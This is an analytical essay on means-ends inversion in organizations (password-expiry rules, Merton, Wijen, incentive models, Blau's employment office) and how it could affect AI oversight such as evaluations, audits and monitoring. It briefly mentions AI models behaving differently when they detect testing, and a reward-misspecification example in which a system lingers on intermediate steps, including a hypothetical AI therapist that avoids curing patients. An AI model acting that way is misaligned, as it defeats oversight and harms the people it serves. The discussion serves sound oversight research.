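# Means-ends inversion in organizations and the design of AI oversight

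## What means-ends inversion is and where AI oversight could suffer it

Means-ends inversion occurs when people in an organization come to treat a rule, measure or procedure as an end in itself, even where it no longer serves the purpose it was adopted for. The sociologist Robert Merton described the pattern in bureaucracies and called it goal displacement. Researchers have since looked for it in charities, schools, hospitals and regulators. It could also happen at the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, which now have a growing set of tests, audits, sign-offs and published safety rules.

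Password expiry, the rule that office workers must change their passwords every few months, is a small and well-documented case. In 2004 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many organizations follow, advised regular changes. It reasoned, plausibly, that a stolen list of passwords would soon be out of date and that an attacker guessing repeatedly would run out of time. But many users made the smallest change the rule allowed, such as raising a number by one. In 2010 researchers built a program that worked out new passwords from old ones, and it succeeded for 41% of them when it could guess offline, away from the login page. NIST advised against periodic changes in 2017, and its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbids systems to require them. A system must force a change only when there is evidence of compromise. Germany's Federal Office for Information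 Security (BSI) dropped its own recommendation of regular changes in 2020.

Many organizations kept the rule anyway. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) covers the public policies of 135 North American colleges and universities, of which 27% required everyone to change passwords regularly and another 10% required it of some groups. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people responsible for log-ins at German companies, recruited through the BSI's own newsletter. In 2023, 45% of the 80 respondents said their company still forced changes.

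Their reasons matter more here than the percentage. Seventeen thought the changes improved security. They may be mistaken, but they are still pursuing the rule's purpose, and Gerlitz and colleagues grant that a forced change might stop an attacker who tries the exact leaked password. Four had no other safeguard, and under the BSI's guidance companies may consider regular changes where they cannot check for compromised accounts. Others said they still had to keep the rule because of a chief executive or an internal policy (four cases), customers (three) or official requirements (five). One respondent, whose company was trying to get rid of password expiry, wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced." The case begins to look like means-ends inversion only here, because staff keep the rule to satisfy the auditor, whether or not it stops intruders.

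### Four things that look like it

Fraud is the easiest to distinguish from inversion, because a fraudster knowingly falsifies a record for gain. Inversion requires no dishonesty, since people can follow the rule to the letter and think they are doing their jobs well. Not all rule-breaking is fraud, either. Catino (2026) argues that violations become inevitable when formal rules and the real demands of the work diverge, which means that a worker who breaks a safety rule sometimes serves its purpose better than a colleague who follows it.

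Policy-practice decoupling occurs when an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of 60 articles, associates this gap with weak monitoring and a lack of sanctions. The organization gains legitimacy from having the policy without changing its daily work. This is close to the opposite of inversion, where people take the rule too seriously.

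Means-ends decoupling is harder to distinguish from means-ends inversion. In decoupling, an organization carries out its policy in full, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Jabbouri and colleagues cite, for example, the British police service, which adopted part-time working and saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this form had become more prevalent and more consequential than the older gap between policy and practice, as outside pressure pushed organizations to do what they had promised. They argued that it makes internal structures more complex, keeps reform going endlessly, and diverts resources from core goals. Decoupling does not require devotion to the rule. If police chiefs would drop or redesign the policy on seeing the figures, it is a failed policy, but if they would defend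 it because following it has become what good management means, it is a case of means-ends inversion.

Some rules fail without inversion because they never worked. Many websites require passwords to include a capital letter, a number and a symbol. NIST abandoned that requirement, explaining that a user who wanted "password" would simply type "Password1!" instead. Password expiry may partly belong in this category, since its benefit was perhaps always small. It is still a candidate for inversion because of how some organizations behaved once the evidence was available.

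Means-ends inversion differs from goal succession, in which an organization that has reached or lost its goal survives by adopting a new one. A charity that turns to a second disease after a vaccine has ended the first has openly changed its end. In means-ends inversion, the organization keeps its stated end but pursues the means instead.

### From purpose to rule to record to consequence

The process is a chain that starts with somebody's **purpose**, such as keeping intruders out of a network. Success is hard to observe directly, since a year without incidents may mean good security or good luck, so they write a **rule** that people can follow, such as changing passwords every 90 days. Outsiders cannot watch everyone follow the rule, so the organization produces a **record**, such as a log, a certificate or a signed form. Finally, somebody attaches a **consequence** to the record, such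 as the company passing its audit, keeping its customer or getting its licence.

The chain can break at each link. Between purpose and rule, the rule may never have served the purpose, or circumstances may have changed since it was written. People may also learn to satisfy the rule in ways its writers did not intend. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that when public agencies define compliance through standardized, automated procedures, officials can satisfy those procedures strategically without honouring the purpose of the rules. It also draws on an older legal debate about the tradeoff in making rules precise. A precise rule leaves less room for arbitrary judgment, but people also know in advance how they will be checked.

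The link between rule and record can fail because the record is false or describes work that nobody did, as in fraud and policy-practice decoupling. The usual remedy is a back-check, a second, independent measurement of something an auditor has already reported on. A back-check can catch a false record, but it cannot show whether a truthful one was worth having.

Oversight that relies on records can fail because a bad record has no consequences, which reduces the exercise to filing. It can also fail because the consequences are so large that people organize their work around the record. Scholars use the term "audit culture" for settings where being checkable by outsiders shapes the work itself. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that in AI regulation, documentation, audits and certificates multiply until compliance is a dominant activity, and regulators infer control from the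 process when they should be looking for its effects. The paper argues that such regimes tend to go this way, but it does not measure how far any of them has gone.

Feedback from results to the rule is often missing altogether, and inversion proper depends on that absence. If consequences depend only on the record and nobody checks whether the rule served its purpose, everyone in the chain has a reason to keep the rule and no occasion to question it. Supervisors are exposed to this as well as the people they supervise. Huizinga and de Bree (2021), in *Exploring the Risk of Goal Displacement in Regulatory Enforcement Agencies*, argue that enforcement agencies are vulnerable because they find it hard to judge whether they have achieved their goals. Huizinga and de Bree think goal displacement may be much more common than people assume in agencies with no tradition of evaluating effects afterwards.

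The missing link is hardest to supply in an opaque field, where practices, causes and results are hard for outsiders to observe or measure. The idea comes from an article by Wijen on sustainability standards. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) note in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* that the article built on Bromley and Powell's distinction. For example, a buyer of certified coffee can inspect the certificate far more easily than the forest.

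### Three signs of inversion

Data doesn't directly show whether someone is devoted to a rule, so an investigator needs outward signs. The three below are a working test for this reference, not an established scale.

1. **Compliance rises while the outcome does not.** More organizations follow the rule, or follow it more completely, and the thing it was meant to improve stays flat or gets worse.
2. **People refuse exceptions that would serve the purpose.** Someone proposes a departure from the rule that would plainly do more for its aim, and the answer is that the rule is the rule.
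3. **The rule outlives evidence against it.** Those in charge learn that it does not work and keep it.

Rising compliance with a flat outcome is the easiest sign of means-ends inversion to find, but also the weakest, because ordinary means-ends decoupling produces the same pattern. Finding it also requires someone to measure the outcome. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers on corporate responsibility to study how companies' programmes affect society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out. The measurement must also cover unsupervised areas, because regulation can push harm into them and make the outcome look better than it is.

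Refused exceptions are the most direct sign of means-ends inversion, because they show somebody choosing the rule over its purpose. The password case is mixed on this point. Some of the colleges that Apthorpe and colleagues studied require less frequent password changes for people who also log in with a second device, or exempt them entirely. Those colleges still depart from NIST guidance, but they are adjusting the rule to serve security, so they are not treating it purely as a ritual.

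An organization may keep a rule after the evidence has turned against it because it hasn't heard the news, and an investigator has to allow for this. Eight months after the BSI changed its advice, a quarter of the respondents in the German survey did not know, though they subscribed to the BSI's newsletter. On an identically worded question, the share of respondents who mentioned password expiry fell from 72% in 2019 to 35% in 2023. (The higher figure of 45% comes from asking about expiry directly.) A rule that organizations are gradually dropping is weak evidence of inversion. A stronger case is the company whose chief executive insisted on expiry after the security department had advised against it, though even there the executive may just have disbelieved the experts.

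A single sign is grounds for suspicion, but a confident finding requires rising compliance without results, at least one of the other two signs, and some reason to rule out honest error.

### The oversight processes for AI

An oversight process is any organized procedure for finding and acting on risks from an AI system. The main ones are these.

- A **model evaluation** is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The danger is that developers come to work for the score.
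- A **third-party evaluator** is an outside body that tests an AI model or examines a company's safety practices. It could end up treating the delivered report as the goal.
- A **safety framework** is a company's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. Staff could complete every step and lose sight of the risk that the threshold stood for.
- A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers could aim at getting it accepted when they ought to be looking for what is wrong with it.
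- **Monitoring** means inspecting a system while it runs, in order to catch faults or dangerous behaviour. A team could count the alerts it has closed and forget to ask what it missed.
- **Human approval** means that a person reviews an AI system's proposed action before it takes effect. The approval can shrink to a click, particularly given automation bias, the human tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

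Inversion could occur in these places, but evidence is needed to show whether it does. There is good reason to look, because the AI field is opaque. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers know what went into their models, which safety problems came up and how internal tests turned out, while outsiders often know none of it. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Yet as of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world, partly because incident reporting and monitoring were lacking.

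They also define an audit as a formal review of whether an organization or system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. Such an audit checks records against rules. It does not check whether the rules serve their purpose, which is the point most in doubt in AI because test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Some models can also tell a test from real deployment and behave differently, whereas in audits of schools or factories only the people can do this.

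All this makes inversion hard to prove, even when it is easy to suspect. When an AI test misses a danger, the simplest explanation is often that the science is young and the test was never good enough, which is not inversion. The most important outcomes, such as catastrophic misuse, are also so rare that an investigator would learn little from years of unchanged harm figures. For AI, then, refusals to make exceptions and rules kept despite contrary evidence should count as stronger evidence of inversion than a comparison of compliance with harm.

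### What each kind of evidence can show

The research on these questions comes in several kinds, and they do not support the same conclusions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How a rule could become an end, and under what conditions to expect it | Whether this happens, and how often |
| Case study | How events unfolded inside one organization, including what people believed | Whether other organizations go the same way |
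| Inquiry | What the records said before an accident and what people actually did | How often the same paperwork preceded no accident |
| Statistics | Whether compliance and outcomes move together across many organizations | What caused the pattern |
| Document study | What organizations wrote down | What they did |
| Experiment | Whether changing one feature of a procedure changes the result | Whether the effect holds elsewhere |
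| Comparison | Which designs go with better results under similar rules | Which of several differences mattered |

Huizinga and de Bree's paper is theoretical and does not count how many agencies are affected. *Indications of Goal Displacement in Regulatory Enforcement Agencies* (2020) collects reports from enforcement professionals, who described several kinds of displacement in their own agencies, including some that they traced to strict output targets. These professionals were well placed to know, but their reports cannot establish how common the problem is or whether enforcement suffered.

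The college password study shows the limits of relying on documents. A posted policy may differ from what the computers enforce, so Apthorpe and colleagues wrote to the IT departments of 100 institutions to check. Four sent useful answers, all of which matched the posted policies. Researchers who study AI companies often face the same problem: they can read published frameworks and reports but have little way to see what staff did on the day of a release.

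## Theories of why rules become ends

Missing feedback explains how a useless rule can survive, but not why anyone would care about it for its own sake. Sociologists have mostly answered by looking at what rules do for the people who follow them. Following a rule can advance an official's career or improve an organization's reputation. Economists and computer scientists have shown that a badly weighted reward can produce the same behaviour in someone who doesn't care about the rule. The difference matters because new incentives should quickly redirect a person who follows a rule for money, but may have little effect on a person who believes in it.

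### Merton on discipline

Merton set out his argument in a 1940 essay, which he later included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Max Weber, the founder of the field, had emphasized the precision, reliability and efficiency of bureaucracies. Merton began by accepting this, then asked what problems the same features cause. His argument has five steps.

1. A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so that others can predict what each of them will do.
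2. Reliability takes discipline, and discipline lasts only if officials feel strongly about doing their duty and staying within their authority.
3. To be safe, the organization instils more of this feeling than the work strictly needs. Merton compared the surplus to the extra strength that an engineer designs into the supports of a bridge.
4. The feeling moves from the organization's aims to the details of the rules. Officials stop seeing the rules as relative to a purpose and treat them as absolute.
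5. When a case comes up that the authors of the rules did not foresee, the officials cannot adapt. The devotion that makes the office efficient in general makes it fail in that case.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and Merton gave several reasons to expect it. Officials' careers are organized around seniority, pay rises and pensions, which reward conformity, so they become timid about departing from the regulations. Because they rarely compete with each other for promotion, they also develop a solidarity that they can turn against clients and elected superiors. Merton thought self-interest was only part of the explanation, and perhaps the smaller part. Officials also take pride in their craft and come to feel that their routines are morally right as well as convenient.

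Merton's best-known example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship in 1927, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The Bureau of Naturalization held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a base in territory that the United States had some claim to. The example shows what Merton meant, but it is a single anecdote. He did not measure how often officials behave this way, or whether long-serving officials do so more than newcomers, as his account of careers would suggest.

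Two years before the bureaucracy essay, Merton described a different route to the same behaviour. *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) classified how people respond to their society's goals and to the approved means of reaching them. Conformists accept both, retreatists give up on both, and rebels try to replace both. Innovators pursue the goals by unapproved means, as a cheating athlete or a fraudster does. Ritualists have absorbed the rules so thoroughly that when the goals prove out of reach, they abandon the goals and keep following the rules.

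This kind of ritualism comes from discouragement, whereas the bureaucrat's comes from too much discipline. In safety work, a reviewer who has privately concluded that nobody can tell whether a system is dangerous might still complete every form with great care. Interviews might not reveal this, since Merton noted that ritualists may have an account of how their actions still serve the original purpose.

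### The case for following the rule anyway

The bureau had a reason for its seemingly absurd decision on Balchen. It explained that counting the Antarctic base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question where it had no authority. A clerk who made the exception would have been settling a territorial claim as a favour to a celebrity. An unknown sailor with the same gap in his residence might not have received that favour.

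Merton himself made much of the case for rules. Rules bind superiors as well as subordinates, so they protect subordinates from arbitrary treatment. Clients want officials to treat their own cases as special, but when an official does this for someone else, people call it favouritism, nepotism or graft. Merton thought this resentment was useful, because it protects work that personal relationships would undermine.

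Fixed rules also guard against poor judgment under pressure. Suppose an AI company's rules forbid releasing a model until a certain test is complete, and the day before launch an executive argues that the test is irrelevant to this model. The executive may be right, but would probably find the argument just as convincing if it were wrong, which is a good reason to have made the rule in advance. It is therefore sometimes correct to follow a rule even when doing so appears to defeat its purpose, because part of that purpose is to make exceptions hard to argue for.

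Refused exceptions are therefore a less direct sign of inversion than they seem. A refusal suggests inversion only if equal treatment and resistance to pressure do not explain it. Officials who apply a rule but refer awkward cases to someone who can amend the rule are still thinking about its purpose. If hundreds of awkward cases arise and nobody refers one, Merton's diagnosis becomes much more plausible.

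### Survival and legitimacy

The sociologist Robert Michels, writing before Merton, described officials who become attached to the organization itself rather than to its rules. In *Political Parties* (1911) he examined socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, who wanted to transform society and believed in democracy. A mass party cannot act without organization, so it hires full-time officials. They acquire skills and information that ordinary members lack. They also become cautious, because they would lose their salary and social position if the party collapsed. A confrontation with the state might advance the cause, but the state could also ban the party, and the officials could lose their posts. The party's survival, at first a condition for reaching its goal, gradually replaces that goal.

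Michels is difficult to apply because caution is often sensible. A party that the police have shut down achieves nothing, and the leaders of a struggling charity or company can argue that their organization would achieve nothing if it closed. To show inversion, one would need to find leaders who passed up a good chance of achieving the goal because taking it would have put the organization at modest risk.

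Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that the cause lies outside the organization. In their account, organizations adopt many of their departments, procedures and programmes because the public, courts, funders and professions regard these as the proper way to do things. Meyer and Rowan called such beliefs myths, meaning that people assume the procedures are effective and don't check. An organization that conforms gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not the procedures work.

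Several of their examples concern safety and prudence. A company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the ban. It commissions econometric analyses because they reassure investors, though perhaps nobody reads or believes them. If a plan fails, managers can point to the analyses as proof that they decided carefully.

Rules that suit the public's expectations tend to be too general to fit daily work well. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations cope by separating the rules from the work. They keep the formal structure on display, let staff solve practical problems informally, and avoid close inspection of either. They also replace verifiable ends with categories that nobody can fail: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." Data on results become a threat, so hospitals try to ignore their cure rates and schools play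 down measures of achievement. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

If this is right, feedback from results to rules is missing partly because people prefer not to have it. An overseer who asks an organization to evaluate its own procedures is then asking it to risk its reputation. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether the arrangement is effective overall, but they suggested that the mutual good faith it depends on may bring out people's best efforts in a situation that the formal rules have made awkward.

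Meyer and Rowan's theory also makes inversion harder to diagnose. A manager who puts up a safety sign to satisfy the insurer has not confused means with ends, since the sign does what the manager wants. New employees may later confuse the two if they come to believe that safety consists of having the signs. The theory explains this change in belief less well than it explains the spread of useless rules, which it explains very well.

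### When outsiders start checking

From the 1980s, many governments and funders replaced outsiders' good faith in organizations with audits. The accounting scholar Michael Power analysed the change in *The Audit Society* (1997). To be auditable, a hospital or university has to write down objectives, set up internal controls and document that the controls operated. The auditor then largely checks the system of control rather than the treatment or teaching itself. Work that produces records gains importance over work that doesn't, and a clean audit may show mainly that the organization has become good at passing audits.

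Power thought an organization could respond to an audit in two ways. It may keep the audit separate from its other work by giving it to a special unit. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, quote his remark that the creation of audit committees and audit officers is an early sign of this. Or the audit may colonize the organization, spreading the audit's values among the staff. Bromley and colleagues describe employees who meet an audit's demands for information even when doing so is irrelevant to performance or undermines it. Colonization is much closer to means-ends inversion, because the staff have adopted the auditor's standard as their own. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and others applied the idea to universities.

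Audits of this kind help explain the shift from policy-practice to means-ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. Outsiders usually check whether an organization carried out a policy, because they can't easily tell whether the policy worked. Bromley and colleagues call the result symbolic implementation. For example, a company may run a recycling scheme conscientiously, with a budget and staff, even though the scheme's contribution to the company's main goals is weak or unclear.

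### Wijen's trade-off

According to Bromley and Powell, an organization that closes the gap between policy and practice may still have a gap between practice and purpose. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, went further, arguing that closing the first gap can widen the second. His argument was about voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for fair-trade coffee or responsibly caught fish, but he expected it to hold in other opaque fields, including health care and financial stability.

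In an opaque field, nobody fully understands what produces a good result, newcomers can't tell which practices to copy, and a farm or factory can pretend to comply. Some organizations will therefore fail to follow a vague standard because they don't know how, and others because they can get away with it.

To get organizations to comply, the people who run the standard write concrete, uniform rules, so that everyone knows what to attend to and violations are easy to spot. They attach strong incentives, such as a price premium for certified goods and the loss of the label for cheats. They also teach everyone the same best practices. Wijen agreed that these measures raise compliance, and that without them many organizations in an opaque field would comply only on paper.

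These measures, however, do not make the causes simpler or local conditions more alike. A concrete rule addresses one of several interacting causes and may shift the problem elsewhere. A uniform rule suits only some places. Strict enforcement also stops people, including those who know local conditions best, from trying something better.

Wijen's main example is the ban on child labour in many standards, including Fairtrade's. The ban is clear, and inspectors can check it. But according to a report by critics of Fairtrade, many small farmers said that enforcing it could reduce a family's income and therefore its children's chances of going to school. The same critics said that requiring small farmers to join cooperatives had strengthened the hold of exploitative cocoa bosses. In both cases, a farmer could comply fully and end up further from the standard's goal.

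Strict rules therefore reduce policy-practice decoupling at the risk of more means-ends decoupling, and flexible rules do the reverse. Wijen noted that the two kinds of failure are not opposites, and a bad standard can produce both, but their remedies conflict. He concluded that no standard in a highly opaque field can fully achieve its goals, but he proposed three ways to reduce the conflict.

- **Think about the whole system before writing the rule.** Standard-setters can map side effects and run simulations or scenarios. In a very poor region, this might lead them to limit children's hours and tasks and require employers to provide schooling, in place of a total ban.
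- **Get people to adopt the goal as their own.** Standard-setters can select applicants who share the goal, train them in it, and let them learn from each other, for instance in farmers' clubs. People who want the result need fewer rules, and overseers can trust them with more discretion.
- **Combine a common core with local variants.** A few principles apply to everyone, and separate versions of the standard cover situations that really differ. A small fishery with little data would not have to meet requirements designed for a large one with plenty.

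The argument itself predicts a drawback to each remedy. People who only pretend to share the goal can exploit discretion meant for those who do, and companies can lobby for local variants that suit them. Wijen accepted that purely self-interested adopters are unlikely to come to believe in the goal. He also limited the claim to opaque fields. In athletics, he thought, results are easy to see, and strict doping tests need not get in the way of fair competition. His paper is theoretical, with illustrations chosen to fit, so it doesn't establish how large the trade-off is. The studies he cited on whether sustainability standards work found effects ranging from positive to negative.

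Haack and Schoeneborn objected that the theory joins two ideas that do not belong together. Policy-practice decoupling, as they read Meyer and Rowan, is about how people construct shared meanings and grant legitimacy, whereas means-ends decoupling is about whether a technique works, which presupposes a fixed end to measure it against. But if people construct their goals socially, those goals change, and people often discover what they want by finding out what they can do. Haack and Schoeneborn also thought the trade-off too static. In their view, some initial hypocrisy may lead to real change, because a company that adopts a policy only for show has made a public promise, and critics can hold it to that promise until its practice matches the policy.

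Wijen (2015) replied in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra* that the theories are compatible. He pointed out that Meyer and Rowan themselves wrote about structures that people take to be rational means to desirable ends. He agreed that symbolic adoption sometimes becomes real adoption, but doubted that it would do so reliably where the parties' interests differ. If pollution controls are expensive, a company that adopted the standard for market access will keep looking for a way around them, however often it talks to the standard-setter.

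Wijen's argument is stronger for anyone who wants to know whether a safeguard works, because a safeguard can only be judged against some end. But the objection exposes a weakness in accusations of inversion, since an organization can always say that its goals have developed. Anyone making the accusation should therefore specify whose purpose the rule was meant to serve, and at what date, preferably from a document that predates the results.

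### Paying for what can be counted

The theories so far depend on beliefs, reputations or attachments, but the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that incentives alone can turn rules into ends. In their multitask model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Pay makes the employee work harder, but it also draws effort towards the tasks that pay best. If an important task is hard to measure, a strong bonus for an easily measured one will pull effort away from it.

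An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how strong the pull can be. A safety reviewer has 40 hours and splits them between documented steps (*x* hours) and searching for hazards that are not on any list (*y* hours). The true value of the work is

√*x* + 2√*y*

so both activities are useful, each has diminishing returns, and searching is worth more. The best split equalizes the value of one more hour on each, which happens when *y* is four times *x*. That gives 8 hours of documented steps, 32 hours of searching and a value of 14.1.

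Suppose the reviewer's manager gives one point of credit for each hour of documented steps but only 0.2 points for each hour of searching, because most searches turn up nothing the manager can see. The reviewer then gains 0.8 points for every hour moved from searching to documentation. A reviewer who wants credit will move all the search hours, and the value will fall to 6.3, less than half of what was possible.

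| The reviewer's situation | Documented steps | Searching | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching earns one fifth; cares only about credit | 40 hours | 0 hours | 6.3 |
| Searching earns one fifth; also cares about true value | 38.7 hours | 1.3 hours | 8.5 |
| Both earn the same; cares about true value even slightly | 8 hours | 32 hours | 14.1 |

The reviewer in the middle row is fairly conscientious and weighs a point of true value as heavily as a point of credit, but this makes surprisingly little difference. Under equal credit, the reviewer earns 40 points however they divide their hours, so even a slight concern for the result is enough to make them choose the best split. Equal credit only removes the incentive to depart from that split, so a reviewer who doesn't care about the result at all could still do whatever is easiest.

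The manager gave searching so little credit because it is hard to see, so often the only way to make the rewards equal is to cut the credit for documentation, and in the extreme to pay a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be the best contract when an important task can't be measured. In the example, a flat salary doesn't reduce effort because the hours are fixed, but a real reviewer might work less.

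Reviewers in this model don't mistake the documented steps for safety, and they may know they are spending their hours on the wrong work. Strictly, then, the model explains behaviour that only looks like means-ends inversion. Changing the rewards should show whether a given case is real inversion or a response to incentives. If reviewers go back to searching once it earns equal credit, the incentive was the problem, but if they keep polishing the documentation, they have developed something more like the attachment Merton described.

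### Rewards that mix means with ends

A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system to maximize a numerical reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed a simple case in which rewarding steps towards a goal, as well as the goal itself, leads to the worst possible result. One might expect such a reward to be harmless or even helpful, since it encourages the system to work as a person would.

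The system moves among three states. In the common state it receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. Success leads to the instrumental state, where the system loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward *M* and then returns the system to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, which yields an average reward of ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

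Suppose the prize is 100 points and the chance of leaving the common state is 1%. Always moving on then earns about 0.97 points per step. If the designers mistakenly give the system 5 points for each step in the instrumental state, staying there earns more than moving on, which averages only about 1 point per step because a long wait follows each prize. The system therefore stays forever and, by the true measure, loses 1 point per step, the worst result any policy can have. With these numbers, any mistaken reward above roughly 1 point would have the same effect.

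Marklund and colleagues proved a more general version. They distinguish a state's reward, which the system earns immediately, from its value, which also includes what it can expect to earn later. A mistaken reward *r̂* conflates the two to degree β if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

For any fixed β above zero, the system ends up stuck in the instrumental state if the prize is large enough and ε is small enough.

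Designers can make this mistake themselves, but the system can also learn it from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may want to be healthy. A common training method assumes that choices reflect only immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people look ahead and the method learns from unlimited comparisons of single steps, it recovers the value of each state and treats that value as the reward.

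Their proof about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. But they say the failure is likely when a system cannot visit the rewarding states often and can visit some valuable but unrewarding states without limit. Both conditions held in an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting patients to resist a compulsion for a minute but never builds up to a cure, because a cured patient would leave.

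Organizations are not reinforcement learners, so the theorem does not apply to them, but its two conditions still help identify where trouble is likely. Safety work has rare successes that are hard to credit to anyone, such as an averted disaster, and intermediate steps that people can repeat indefinitely, such as completing a review. A known technique in reinforcement learning suggests a partial remedy, which is to reward progress and take the reward back if the system loses that progress, so that it gains nothing by lingering or going in circles. Similarly, a safety team could get credit for a review when it changes what the team knows or does, and none for repeating it.

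### Proxy compliance in AI

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applied the economics of incentives to AI. In its model, a vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, such as a bank or hospital. The vendor chooses how auditable to make the system and how much to spend on reducing harm. It must reach a minimum level of auditability to make the sale. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can penalize the vendor for harm only if someone produces evidence.

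The vendor does best by meeting the auditability requirement exactly, because exceeding it would cost money and help the regulator build a case. How much the vendor spends on reducing harm depends on how likely it is to be penalized. Lock-in lowers that likelihood because a deployer that has built its work around the system cannot credibly threaten to leave, so it has less use for evidence of harm and monitors less. The vendor then does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor fully meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

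In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to eliminate it. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor reduces it only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%. Adding a strong independent audit that doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation lowers it to zero. Mandatory incident reporting and liability for actual harm also help in the model, because the vendor can't weaken them by making itself harder to audit. The numbers were chosen for illustration, so the example supports the direction of these effects but not their size in practice. The model also leaves out competition between vendors and concern for long-term reputation, either of which might make a vendor more careful.

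As in the multitask model, no one confuses the means with the end, and the vendor knows that its documentation is a proxy. But this model does explain how paperwork can stay in perfect order while harm increases, because greater lock-in leads the vendor to spend less on prevention but does not change the visible requirement.

Burnat and Davidson would give a regulator different advice about documentation than Wijen would. In their proxy-compliance model, a higher auditability requirement always reduces harm, because more auditability always means more evidence. Wijen worried that in an opaque field the requirement itself may be aimed at the wrong thing, a possibility the model does not include. Which view is the better guide to AI depends on whether the required documents help anyone detect the harms that matter. The same question applies to independent audits. Burnat and Davidson warn that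 auditors and the companies they audit can share an interest in looking rigorous, in which case the audit becomes another form of proxy compliance and adds little to the vendor's risk of a penalty.

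## Case studies of bureaucracies, nonprofits and audited professions

Merton supported his account of goal displacement with an anecdote about a pilot. Three of his students at Columbia University, Peter Blau, Philip Selznick and Alvin Gouldner, spent months inside organizations in the 1940s and early 1950s, studying how people treated their rules in practice. Other researchers later did the same in charities and universities.

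### Blau's employment office

In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Blau described a state employment agency whose interviewers took job openings from employers and tried to fill them with people out of work. He watched and questioned the staff for several months and compared what he saw with the agency's statistics on each interviewer.

In a 1956 article on performance measurement, V. F. Ridgway retold the case of interviewers whose job was to find work for applicants. Supervisors couldn't easily see how well an interviewer did that, so for a time they mainly counted interviews, and the interviewers did as many as they could. According to Martin's summary of the article, interviews became fast and very few applicants got a job.

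The agency then began to record eight things about each interviewer, including how many clients they referred to employers and how many of those clients were hired. This was a sensible correction, but interviewers found ways to improve the new figures too. Some hid good openings from their colleagues to save them for their own clients. Others used workers whom an employer had laid off for a few days and meant to take back. The interviewer would confirm this with the employer, write out a job order, and refer the worker to the job he already had, which counted as a placement.

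These interviewers probably knew what they were doing, so the episode fits the economists' account of badly weighted rewards better than Merton's account of devotion to rules. Blau's comparison of two sections of the office is more informative, because both worked under the same system of records. Interviewers in one section hoarded openings, and the most competitive among them had the best personal figures. The other section shared openings, disapproved of hoarding, and filled a larger proportion of the openings it received. A supervisor who looked only at individual figures would have rewarded interviewers whose hoarding hurt the office's overall performance.

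Blau gave several reasons for the difference. The supervisor of the cooperative section put less weight on the figures when rating staff. Its members had more secure jobs, and they had trained together and come to see their work as a service to clients. With only a handful of interviewers in each section, Blau could not tell which reason mattered most. But the comparison shows that people can work under detailed performance records without giving up the purpose of the job.

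The records also changed how supervisors dealt with staff. Blau argued in *Formal Organization* that evaluation by performance records tends to reverse the flow of interaction between superior and subordinate. Supervisors have less need to check on staff when they already have the figures, and staff who are worried about their figures have a reason to go to them for help.

Ridgway doubted that better measurement alone would solve the problem. Someone who answers to several measures has to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Combining the measures into a single weighted score removes the need for that judgment in theory, but Ridgway reported that when the US Air Force used such a score, it set crews against each other, lowered morale and distorted communication.

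### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Its leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, and called this the grass-roots approach. Selznick spent about a year there in the early 1940s, reading the agency's files and interviewing its staff, and published the results in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

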